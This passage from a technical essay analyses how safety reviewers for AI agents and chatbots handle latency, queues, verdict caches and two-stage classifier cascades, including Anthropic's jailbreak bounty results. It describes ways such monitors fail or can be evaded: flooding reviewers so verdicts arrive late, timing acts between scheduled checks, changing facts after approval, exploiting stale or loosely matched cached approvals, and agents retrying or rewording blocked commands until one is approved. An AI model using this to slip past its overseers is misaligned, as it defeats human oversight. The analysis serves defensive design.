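Sundaresan's remedy is to serve requests in order of apparent length, shortest first, which cut the median latency of short requests by 70% to 76% when the queue was full. In safety review, that ordering would also determine which items miss the deadline. Long and complicated commands would go to the back of the queue, and if the system fails open, they would be the ones that run without a verdict.

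The simple model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the reviewer works through items whose deadline has already passed. Suppose the system turns an item away whenever 14 others are already queuing or under review. At 9.5 arrivals a second, the standard formula for a queue of limited length implies that it turns away 4.5% of items, and fewer than 1% of all items are late. In total, about 5% go without the reviewer's verdict by the deadline, instead of 37%. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives a similar estimate for AI servers in general: near full load, admitting 5% fewer requests can cut the 99th-percentile latency by 30% or more. The items turned away still need a verdict from the failure rule, but they get it immediately.

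### Blocking review or after-the-fact review

The choice between blocking and after-the-fact review depends on how much of the harm someone can undo and how fast the rest accumulates. Let *H* be the cost of a harmful item that nobody stops, *s* the share of that cost that has become permanent by the time a later review would catch it, and *w* the cost of making one harmless item wait. Leaving aside false positives, which cost something in either case, blocking review is worthwhile when

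π*t**s**H* > (1 − π)*w*.

If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of them, blocking is worthwhile when *sH* is more than about 1,110 times *w*. If a developer waits 2 seconds per command, that threshold is about 37 minutes of work. Deleting a shared branch does all its damage at once, so *s* is 1, and blocking is worthwhile if an unwanted deletion takes more than about 37 minutes to fix. If a later review could still prevent 95% of the damage, the threshold would be about 12 hours.

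Posts on social networks lie in between, because their harm grows with their audience. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated illegal posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 users and compared various removal delays with no removal at all. With an average delay below nine hours, removal prevented 95% to 100% of the spread. With an average of one day, it prevented only about 60% of views, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference to how common such posts were. The simulated delays are random, so when the average is a day, 37% of posts stay up longer than a day. The model also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as others; if they are more appealing, late removal achieves less than these figures suggest. Live video and short-lived phishing sites leave far less time to act.

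A system can also limit an item without blocking it. Truong and colleagues suggest showing a doubtful post to fewer people until a careful review is complete, which reduces *s* without forcing a hasty verdict.

### Verdicts on unfinished output

A chatbot's answer usually appears a few words at a time, so a reviewer can stop it partway. Microsoft's default in 2024 was to check each chunk of text before releasing it. Approved customers could choose to show the text immediately while the filter ran alongside, and Microsoft guaranteed a signal within about 1,000 characters of any violation. That limits the harm of a long set of instructions, but a whole password could appear before the signal. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* covers the same choice for Amazon's hosted models and describes checking before release as slower but more accurate.

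Review is difficult when the reviewer has to judge a text before seeing its ending. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, took a seven-billion-parameter detector trained on complete answers and applied it after every token. The detector wrongly stopped 37% of harmless answers, compared with 7% when it judged them whole. This is partly because every check is another chance of a false alarm. With 500 independent checks, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check would stop 39% of harmless answers.

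Li and colleagues then trained a detector of the same size on labels for individual tokens, and had it stop an answer only after *k* suspicious tokens. It caught 97% of harmful answers, wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones, and on average stopped harmful answers after 18% of their length. Raising *k* increased precision (the share of stops that were correct) from about 84% to 98%, but lowered recall (the share of harmful answers caught) from 99% to 91%. These figures come from a test set in which over 40% of answers were harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful, about 4% of the detector's stops would be correct.

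*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) traces the study of when to stop collecting evidence to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945. For each new piece of evidence, the test computes how much more probable that piece would be if the item were harmful than if it were harmless, and multiplies these ratios together. It declares the item harmful when the product reaches about *t*/*f*, and harmless when the product falls to about (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), where *t* is the share of harmful items to be caught and *f* is the false-positive rate. To catch 90% of harm with a 1% false-positive rate, the limits are about 90 and 0.1. When choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, no other test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average.

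The lower limit is unsafe for text that is still growing. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins by condemning poaching and then explains how to do it. A reviewer can block an output early, but it must read to the end before allowing one. It needs a guarantee that a harmless output, however long, has only a small chance of ever triggering a stop.

An anytime-valid test can stop at any point and still keep the chance of a false rejection at or below a chosen limit *f*. As *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains, such a test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a hypothesis, here that the output is harmless, as each piece of evidence arrives. It rejects the hypothesis when its wealth reaches 1/*f*. The limit holds if no bet is favourable when the hypothesis is true and wealth never goes below zero. *E-valuator*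 (2025) applied sequential testing to AI systems solving mathematics problems. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, it ended failing attempts after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. That rate is far too high for blocking ordinary work, and a lower one would require more evidence and therefore later stops.

No stopping rule can supply evidence that has yet to appear. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had models look for errors in another model's reasoning, either step by step or after it was complete. The models missed 38% of flawed reasoning when it was complete and 42% when they checked it step by step. In the step-by-step checks, the weakest model also raised a false alarm on 82% of sound reasoning, while Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 3%. Accumulating false alarms are therefore mainly a problem for the cheap models that operators would most like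 to use here.

### Load that arrives when capacity is short

An attacker who can't fool the reviewer may still be able to delay it by adding to its load. In the running example, 1.5 extra escalations a second raise the share of reviews that are late from 1.8% to 37%. If the first stage escalates everything the attacker sends, this takes only 1.5% more total traffic. The attacker can then get harmful items through if the system fails open, or stop everyone else's work if it fails closed.

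Reserved capacity is the most direct defence. To keep late reviews at 1.8% when escalations double from 8 to 16 a second, the reviewer must be able to handle 18 a second. At the normal rate of 8, it would be idle more than half the time.

Rate limits cost less, but they also restrict honest customers with heavy workloads, and an attacker with many accounts can stay below each limit. An operator can instead give groups of customers separate reviewers, so that a flood from one group can't delay the rest. But two reviewers that can each handle 5 items a second, and each receive 4, are late 13.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a single reviewer that can handle 10 a second and receives all 8.

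### Harm that finishes before the verdict

A verdict can arrive after the act is over even without an adversary. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that watch robots for signs of failure and estimated the last moment at which each failing robot could still have recovered. When the robot was left to continue on its own, each monitor raised its alarm after that moment in more than half of the runs where the two times could be compared. An adversary can make late verdicts the norm by choosing acts that finish quickly.

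The defence is to hold irreversible acts until the verdict arrives and let reversible ones proceed. This delays every held act, but an operator can reduce the number held by making more acts reversible, for example by keeping deleted branches for a week. Classifying acts then becomes a safety decision, because the system will not hold an irreversible act that someone has labelled reversible.

Randomly timed checks help against an adversary who relies on knowing when checks occur. If a reviewer inspects a system exactly every ten minutes, an act that takes one minute can fall between inspections every time. If the gaps are random, with an exponential distribution and the same average, an inspection falls within that minute 9.5% of the time, whenever the act begins. However, some of the random gaps are longer than ten minutes, so an act lasting ten minutes, which could never escape the fixed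 schedule, would escape the random one 37% of the time.

### Facts that change between check and use

The third kind of hostile timing exploits the *check-to-use gap*, the interval between a verdict and the act it permits. Security researchers described this flaw in operating systems in the 1970s, and Bishop and Dilger (1996) analysed one common form of it in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. In their standard example, a program with full rights over a computer writes to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. The program checks that the user may write to the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. If the name refers to a different file by then, the program opens a file it never checked.

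Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The program must have an interval between a check and an act that relies on it, and someone untrusted must be able to change the relevant facts during that interval. Removing either condition prevents the exploit. Their analysis also shows that file names are risky because the system looks up a name afresh each time. A file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to the same file, so a program that checks and writes through one descriptor can't end up at a different file.

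The same reasoning applies to the coding agent's branches, whose contents can change while their names stay the same. The agent can prevent this problem by using a command that deletes the branch only if it still points to the version the reviewer saw. AI agents often lack such protection. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for it.

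Shortening the gap between verdict and action helps protect against accidental changes. If a branch changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes within 2 seconds of approval is 0.06%, compared with 63% if the agent waits an hour to act. These odds don't apply to an adversary who chooses when to make the change, and adding a random delay after the verdict would only widen the gap.

The standard defence is therefore to recheck at the moment of execution, as *AuthGuard-R* does when it rejects commands based on out-of-date information. A full second review takes time and adds to the queue. If a fifth of escalated items needed one, the load in the running example would rise from 8 to 9.6 reviews per second, and 45% of reviews would be late. Comparing version numbers takes almost no time, so the system can do that first and repeat the review only for items that have changed. This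 works only for facts that have a version number, such as a branch's contents. A colleague's decision that they still need the branch may not be recorded anywhere the system can check.

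## When an earlier verdict can safely be reused

A verdict cache deliberately lengthens the gap between check and use, because it applies one verdict to matching items that arrive minutes or hours later. This can save a lot of time. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a reviewer that checks the requests a coding agent's programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. An average task produces about 28,000 of these requests. Fixed rules settle most of them, stored verdicts settle about 920, and about eight go to a language model, which takes 3.3 seconds each time. Sending those 920 to the model too would add about 50 minutes to a task that takes less than two.

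### What the key must contain

Let *v*(*x*, *c*) be the verdict that a new review would give on item *x* in context *c*. The context is everything outside the item that affects the verdict, such as the folder a command runs in, what the user asked for, and the operator's policy. The cache computes a key *k*(*x*, *c*) and returns a stored verdict whenever the keys match. Reuse is safe only if

*k*(*x*, *c*) = *k*(*x*′, *c*′) implies *v*(*x*, *c*) = *v*(*x*′, *c*′).

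In other words, the key must contain everything the verdict depends on.

A command that deletes every file in the current folder is harmless in a scratch folder, where an agent keeps temporary files, but destructive in a production folder that holds a live website. If the reviewer first sees the command in the scratch folder, it correctly allows it. A cache keyed only on the command's text, which is the same in both folders, will then return that approval in the production folder, where a new review would block the command.

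Suppose 95% of the runs happen in scratch folders and 5% in production, in random order, and the reviewer correctly approves every scratch run and blocks every production run. The stored verdict is an approval 95% of the time, so once the cache has an entry, a production run has a 95% chance of going ahead, compared with zero without the cache.

Adding the folder to the key solves this problem, but some context is harder to record. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) gives the example of a command that reads a stored password from a Kubernetes cluster. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may type the same command, and a key computed only from its text can't tell them apart. Yang tested a cache that reused the verdict of the most similar earlier action. On 98 actions whose verdict depends on intent, it was right about 58% of the time, close to chance. Restricting reuse to the closest matches didn't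 help much, since no cut-off reached 95% precision. Showing the earlier cases to the reviewer as evidence raised its accuracy from 70% to 84%, but each action still needs a review.

The user's request can also change the verdict. In Joos and Pradel's system, an agent may edit the shell's start-up file if the user asked it to change the shell's settings, but not if the user only wanted a README file updated. The system therefore discards its stored verdicts at the end of each task. The same problem arises in conversations. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a reviewer that checks each unique user message only once, to avoid repeating work. This suits a long, self-contained request better than "yes, go ahead", because what that reply approves depends on the messages before it.

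It may not be possible to list the relevant context in advance. Gilday (2026), in *How We Made Redundant Security Analysis Nearly Free Without Trading Away Correctness*, describes an AI agent that decides whether a code scanner's warnings are real. The agent dismissed one warning because other code in the project cleaned the dangerous input. After someone removed that code, the scanner issued the same warning with the same identification number, since the flagged line hadn't changed, but the earlier dismissal was now wrong. Adding more of the surrounding code to the cache key might not have helped, because the deciding fact can be in a configuration file that nobody thought to include.

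Gilday's solution is to store the model's replies instead of the agent's final verdicts. The agent reruns each analysis on the current files, and the cache returns a stored reply only if the entire conversation so far is byte-for-byte identical. If a file the agent reads has changed, the conversation no longer matches and the model generates a new reply. The cache key contains everything the model has seen. It omits anything the agent didn't read, but a new analysis would probably have missed that too.

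Designers who choose the fields of a cache key by hand can easily leave one out. Vella (2026) explains in the comments of *cache.rs*, a source file from a policy engine for AI agents, why the key needs a tool's parameters and the IP address behind a domain name. Without the parameters, an approval for a harmless use of a tool would also cover a harmful one, and without the address, an approval would still apply after the name had come to point to a different machine. Vella also records a bug in which a missing agent name and an empty one produced the same key, so two customers could share verdicts. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which reuses human decisions, also requires that the original reviewer's credentials still be valid.

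### The cache in Cisco's DefenseClaw

DefenseClaw can call a language model to review prompts, replies and tool calls. Its cache stores the model's verdicts, while the tool's fixed rules continue to run separately. Cisco lists four fields in the key:

- the kind of check, such as a search for personal data or for malicious instructions
- the name of the reviewing model
- the direction, meaning whether the text is a prompt, a reply or a tool call
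- the content, which for a check on a tool call is the tool's name and arguments.

An entry lasts 30 seconds by default, and the cache holds up to 4,096 entries. When full, the cache first removes entries that are no longer valid and then, if necessary, an arbitrary one. Losing an entry is safe because the model reviews the item again.

The cache key doesn't include the operator's policy, although the policy contains the model's instructions and the categories of harm to look for. DefenseClaw therefore stores a generation number with each verdict and raises the current number whenever the operator reloads the policy. A verdict with an old number counts as a miss, so even a small policy change invalidates the whole cache. Under Cisco's *Policies*, operators can also write exceptions with an expiry date. DefenseClaw applies these after the model's verdict, so a cached verdict can't keep an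 expired exception in effect.

The key also leaves out the user's identity, the earlier conversation and, unless it appears in the arguments, the folder. Cisco nevertheless calls the cache "correctness-neutral". That is fair if it means that the cache returns the verdict the model would have given, because the content field holds all the text the model reads. Cisco's *Multi-turn context* explains that the checks work only on the content they receive, and that separate code handles the record of recent conversation. If the folder is missing from the key, the model doesn't receive it either, so it would judge the deletion command identically in the scratch and production folders even without the cache.

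If a correct verdict depends on context the reviewer can't see, a cache that reproduces the reviewer's verdicts will also reproduce its mistakes. The cache reproduces those verdicts reliably only while its key covers everything the model reads. If a developer let the model read the conversation but forgot to add it to the key, the cache would start returning approvals from other conversations. DefenseClaw's key leaves out the transcript, so it would be unsafe for a reviewer like the one at the security company Dreadnode, which reads the policy, part of the agent's transcript and the proposed tool call. A key that included the transcript would be safe, but it would rarely match because the transcript grows as the agent works.

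Vella's engine avoids the problem by not storing verdicts that depend on the session, for example on how many calls the agent has made or what it did earlier. It reviews those items every time. Caching therefore saves no time on the actions that need the most context, but this seems a reasonable tradeoff because a reused verdict could approve an action based on a different session.

### How quickly verdicts go stale

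A generation number handles changes the operator announces. For other changes, such as a colleague adding work to a branch, the cache has to rely on the entry expiring.

Suppose the relevant facts change at random at an average rate θ. A verdict of age *a* then has a chance of 1 − e^(−θ*a*) of resting on facts that have changed. If hits are spread evenly over a lifetime τ, averaging this chance over all ages from zero to τ gives

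stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−θτ)) / (θτ).

When the lifetime is a tenth of the average time between changes, θτ is 0.1 and about 4.8% of reused verdicts are stale. For small θτ, the stale share is roughly θτ/2, so halving the lifetime roughly halves the share.

A longer lifetime also saves more reviews, but with diminishing returns. If a command recurs *n* times per lifetime on average, each review serves *n* later runs, and the cache avoids a share *n*/(1 + *n*) of reviews. The following figures are for a command that recurs once a minute and depends on facts that change once an hour:

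| Lifetime | Reviews avoided | Reused verdicts that are stale |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 33% | 0.4% |
| 5 minutes | 83% | 4.1% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 37% |

Extending the time limit for reusing a verdict from 30 seconds to 5 minutes is probably worthwhile for reversible actions. Extending it from 5 minutes to an hour avoids only a little more work and makes stale verdicts nine times as common.

Only changes that would alter the verdict should count towards θ. If colleagues edit a file every hour but deleting it would be wrong throughout, a stored refusal to delete it never becomes stale. Agents often repeat a command soon after its first run, in which case fewer cache hits are stale than the formula predicts. If the cache restarts an entry's expiry clock at every hit, a popular entry may never expire.

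Joos and Pradel keep cache entries until the task ends, however long that takes. They acknowledge that if an attacker rewrites a script after the reviewer has approved it, the cache will let the altered script run. The damage is limited because the system also reviews each action the script attempts, such as deleting a file or connecting to another computer, unless a stored approval already covers that action.

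### Why approvals and refusals differ

A cache can change the error rates even with a complete key and no stale facts, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. Gilday got different verdicts from repeated analyses of identical code, and counts consistency among the benefits of caching, but whether consistency helps depends on which verdict the cache preserves.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly allows a harmful command 5% of the time, independently on each review, and an agent tries the command 20 times. With a new review each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Storing verdicts changes both this chance and the average number of times the command runs:

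| Verdicts stored | Chance of at least one wrong approval | Average harmful runs in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 1.0 |
| Approvals and refusals | 5% | 1.0 |
| Refusals only | 5% | 0.05 |
| Approvals only | 64% | 7.8 |

Storing refusals prevents an agent from retrying a harmful command until the reviewer approves it by mistake, but storing a wrong approval lets the command run on every try until the entry expires. If the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful command one time in 20, storing both kinds of verdict leaves the average number of harmful runs the same as with no caching but concentrates them, so that one time in 20 the command runs on every try. For deleting a shared branch, the chance of any wrong approval matters most, since the first run does all the damage. For a command that leaks new data each time it runs, the average number of runs matters more.

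An operator who caches only refusals accepts more false positives. By the same arithmetic, if the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless commands, the system will block a repeated harmless command an average of 7.8 times in 20 tries.

Wrong refusals are easier to correct than wrong approvals because people complain about them. A wrong approval stays in the cache and keeps being reused unnoticed. Avdimetaj (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Account of Semantic Caching*, points out that an operator's dashboard counts a wrong reuse as an ordinary hit, so speed and cost both appear to improve.

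Operators can compensate by giving approvals a shorter lifetime than refusals, or by storing an approval only after two reviews agree. If the reviews' errors were independent, the second review would reduce wrong stored approvals from 5% to 0.25%, but Kohli's finding that language models tend to make the same mistakes suggests a smaller gain. Operators could also send a random 1% of reused approvals for a new review. In the example, this would expose a wrong approval after about 105 uses on average, which is soon enough for a minor leak but far too late for an irreversible deletion.

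Stored refusals also offer limited protection. If the reviewer makes the same mistake on a command every time, new reviews give the agent no extra chances, so the cache makes no difference. If the agent rewrites a blocked command, the new text won't match an exact key, and the agent gets another review with another 5% chance of approval. This is an argument for matching refusals more broadly than approvals.

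Joos and Pradel's system does the reverse. Its model can extend an approval from one file to everything in a parent folder, while a refusal covers only repeats of the same request. A stored refusal overrides a broader approval. In 340 test attacks, the cache wrongly allowed access to a critical resource twice. In one case, the model had approved a harmless request to read a system setting and extended the approval to the whole folder tree, which also contained the attack's target. Joos and Pradel note that the reviewer allowed the same access in other tests without using the cache, so the cache may not have caused the harm. Two cases are also too few to measure the risk of broad approvals.

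The system should not cache a failed review. If the reviewer crashes and the system fails open, caching the result as an approval would let the same input through without review until the entry expires, even after the reviewer recovers. *judge* (2026), a software package for caching verdicts, does not cache errors.

### Exact keys and similarity keys

An exact key matches only when every included field is identical. Yang's earlier *AgentTrust* (2026) computes a short digital fingerprint of the whole request and returns the stored verdict if the fingerprints match and the entry hasn't expired. Even a trivial rewording causes a miss.

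A similarity key allows a verdict to be reused even when the wording changes. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with related meanings close together, and the cache reuses a verdict when the new text is close enough to an old one. This produces more hits, but texts that are close in meaning can still need different verdicts. For example, "delete the merged branches" and "delete the unmerged branches" are about the same subject and differ by one word, but the first usually removes copies of finished work, while the second may destroy the only copy of unfinished work.

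Avdimetaj gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words but need different answers. Such pairs come from a set of more than 108,000 built to test whether software detects reversed meanings. Models that did well on ordinary paraphrases scored below 40% on it before special training. Avdimetaj also proves that if some pairs with different correct answers are as similar as any pair can be, no similarity threshold removes every error. Raising the threshold can discard safe matches while keeping these unsafe ones. Systems such as vCache, which learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt, try to manage the error rate instead.

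*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often caches reuse stored answers unsafely. Its 3,225 test pairs included cases where the user's authorisation, the state of a tool or the relevant date had changed. GPTCache, a widely copied design that relies on similarity, reused answers that were no longer safe in 21.2% of its hits at a similarity threshold of 0.70 and 10.4% at 0.90. The paper's own system uses similarity only to find a candidate, then lists the conditions that made the old answer acceptable and compares them with the new request. A direct contradiction rules out immediate reuse, however well the other conditions match, and a slower check settles some of the doubtful cases.

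With these checks, about 0.4% of hits were unsafe, and the system safely reused answers for 40% of requests, about the same as GPTCache at the stricter threshold. The test set contained many deliberately changed conditions, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer errors in both systems. The comparison still suggests that checking the context improves safety more than requiring closer wording.

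*From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that looser matching of similarity keys produces more cache hits but also makes it easier for an adversary to craft a text that matches an unrelated entry. *LaCache* (2026) proposes a cache in which matching keys provably mean the same thing. That would deal with misleading wording, but it would not distinguish Yang's engineer from the thief, because their commands mean the same thing.

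Broad matching is easier to justify for refusals than for approvals. If a refusal is reused too loosely, it blocks a harmless item, and someone may report the mistake. A bank of banned images, such as Meta's, can therefore reasonably match edited copies, although one wrong entry may then block many innocent posts. Reusing an approval too loosely lets harm through without anyone noticing, so it is safer to require an exact match on the item and its full context.

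### Prompt caching

AI companies also offer prompt caching, which avoids these risks. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes internal values for each token that don't depend on later tokens. The provider can store the values for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. The model still reads the rest of the prompt and produces a new verdict, so its error rates stay the same.

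Prompt caching suits safety review because the reviewer's instructions are usually long and identical from one item to the next. If the policy takes up 4,000 tokens and each command 200, the model processes only about 5% of the input afresh. The policy must come first, since a different command at the start would prevent the rest from matching the cache. Prompt caching doesn't shorten the time the model takes to write its reasons, so it saves a smaller share of the total time when the reviewer writes a long explanation than when it gives a one-word answer.

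A system can combine prompt caching with a verdict cache, as *AgentTrust* does. It returns a stored verdict for an exact match and otherwise calls the model, using the provider's prompt caching. It also has an intermediate mode that sends the model only the earlier verdict and what has changed since the last review. This mode saves tokens, but a mistake in the earlier verdict could influence the new one. With prompt caching alone, the model would read the deletion command and its folder each time, so it could allow the command in the scratch folder and block it in production.

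## Experiments on fast, slow and two-stage reviewers

A verdict cache saves time by skipping reviews. An operator can also make each review faster, for example by using a smaller model, allowing less reasoning or judging text before it is finished. These changes can alter the verdicts, and researchers have run controlled tests to measure how much.

The most complete tests come from Anthropic, which screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its reviewers are *classifiers*, models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules about what is allowed. They must withstand *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*,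 the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

### Reusing the guarded model's computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two designs that save compute by reusing work the guarded model has already done. One was a probe, and the other was a copy of the model's final layer, retrained to classify prompts and fed by the model's earlier layers. They compared these with separate classifiers of four sizes, which needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the largest model. They measured how many of about 6,500 harmful prompts each classifier caught at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

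The best probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers, with a compute overhead of about 0.1%. The retrained layer did about as well as the 25% classifier, with an overhead of about 4%. Both overhead figures are illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

How a probe combined its token scores made a large difference. A probe that used the mean did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. A better probe kept a running average in which each new token counted for half, and used the highest value of that average. For example, a 1,000-token prompt might contain a run of 20 dangerous tokens that score 0.9, while the rest score 0.05. The mean is then about 0.07, hardly more than for a harmless prompt, but the running average peaks at about 0.9.

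Cunningham and colleagues also used these designs as the first stage of a cascade, with the largest model as the second. This cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. By the formula for a cascade's compute, a tenfold saving requires the retrained layer to escalate fewer than about 6% of harmless prompts, or the probe fewer than about 10%. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the largest model alone, because the first stage removed more of that model's false positives than of its correct flags.

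Many of the harmful prompts came from people attacking a different filter, so nobody had tried to fool the filters tested here. A fixed set of old prompts can't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get past the first stage.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that starts with a probe, and paid people to attack the cascade. The probe reads activations from every layer of the guarded model and gives a score after each token, so the system can stop a reply partway. The score is a *logit*, which is positive when harm is more likely than not and zero when the odds are even.

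Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange (a prompt and its reply). Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared paragraph, since one of its two copies is labelled "harmful".

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first was to average the logits of 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only a single number. The second change was to the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. The penalty at position *t* has the weight

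*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ),

where *z*ₜ is the smoothed logit, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and τ is a constant, set to 1. A position with a logit of 3 therefore counts about 150 times as much as one with a logit of −2. The probe can rate the shared paragraph harmless at almost no penalty, even in the exchange labelled harmful. A confident false flag anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a reply.

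The probe was tested on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. Each of the two changes reduced the share of successful attacks, and together they reduced it further, to about 1.4%. This was nearly as good as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and better than a classifier a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

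In the full system, an exchange goes to the Haiku classifier whenever the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The final score is then

*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier.

The probe's logit thus has slightly more than half the weight in the final score for the exchanges it escalates. If the system blocked every exchange with a final score above zero, it would release an escalated exchange only if the classifier's logit were at least about 1.2 times as far below zero as the probe's was above it.

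As in McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, the two stages seem to make different mistakes. On the stored attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

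### Four systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The "last generation" uses one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The "exchange classifier" is a single model that judges the reply together with the prompt. The "two-stage cascade" puts a smaller language model in front of the Haiku classifier. The "production" system replaces that smaller model with the probe.

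The attackers had eight questions about weapons and could earn up to $35,000. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table adds 95% Poisson intervals, the range of underlying rates compatible with each count if discoveries occur independently.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) | Real traffic refused |
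|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. The counts are too small to rank the last three. If the production system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, attackers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time.

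There is better evidence that the newer systems as a group improved on the previous generation. If all four systems were equally robust, the previous generation would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but attackers learn from failed attempts and refine the ones that nearly worked, so the real uncertainty is larger.

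In 198,000 attempts against the production system, no attacker found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Attackers had found four against the previous generation, but in three and a half times as many attempts. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts would have been about one in three. The reward programme for the two-stage cascade also produced no such jailbreak, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

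The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave attackers sample questions with the marking scheme. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Some of these changes probably helped attackers, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are, but nobody can separate the effects.

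### Where the savings came from

The cost figures are better supported. In the two-stage cascade, the first model costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. Its share of the total cost should therefore be (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1), or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from the newer second-stage model, which was already three times cheaper when run alone on all traffic. The remaining changes, including the addition of the first stage, therefore cut the cost by a further factor of about 1.8. The cost formula gives a factor of 2.3 for adding the first stage, so the published inputs are slightly inconsistent, perhaps because of rounding.

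The probe saved much more compute because it made the first stage require almost none. Cutting the cascade's compute of 27.8 by 77% leaves 6.4. The production system also reduced the escalated share from 10% to 5.5%, which brings the total down to 3.5, the reported figure. Anthropic puts the resulting overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

The 5.5% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a system classifies real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Per million queries, the probe would have escalated about 55,000 and the system would have refused about 500, so the second stage would have released 99% of what it received. The deployment is good evidence about compute use and refusals on ordinary traffic, but it doesn't measure the false-negative rate.

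Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the table, however, the last generation's rate is 0.073%, so the drop from that system is about a third. The production system also refused more than the two-stage cascade did. The models and periods differed, and some refusals were presumably correct, so the figures allow only a rough comparison of false positives.

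*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports compute use but not delay. The probe produces a score with each token, so most users should notice no delay, but an escalated exchange needs a second model to run. If the system holds back the reply until that model finishes, about one exchange in eighteen is slower. An operator setting a latency budget would need to know whether the wait is 50 milliseconds or two seconds.

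### How much a reviewer needs to reason

Reviewers that write out their reasoning are slower than those that answer directly. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a reviewer that argued both for and against harm took 0.664 seconds per item, compared with 0.067 seconds for a direct answer.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) varied the length of the reasoning while keeping the same eight-billion-parameter base model. A larger model wrote explanations averaging 15 sentences for the training examples, then shortened them to between one and ten sentences. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a separate reviewer on each length. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

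| Reasoning before the verdict | F1 on standard safety tests | F1 on custom policies | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.019 seconds |
| One sentence | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.026 seconds |
| Full | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.051 seconds |

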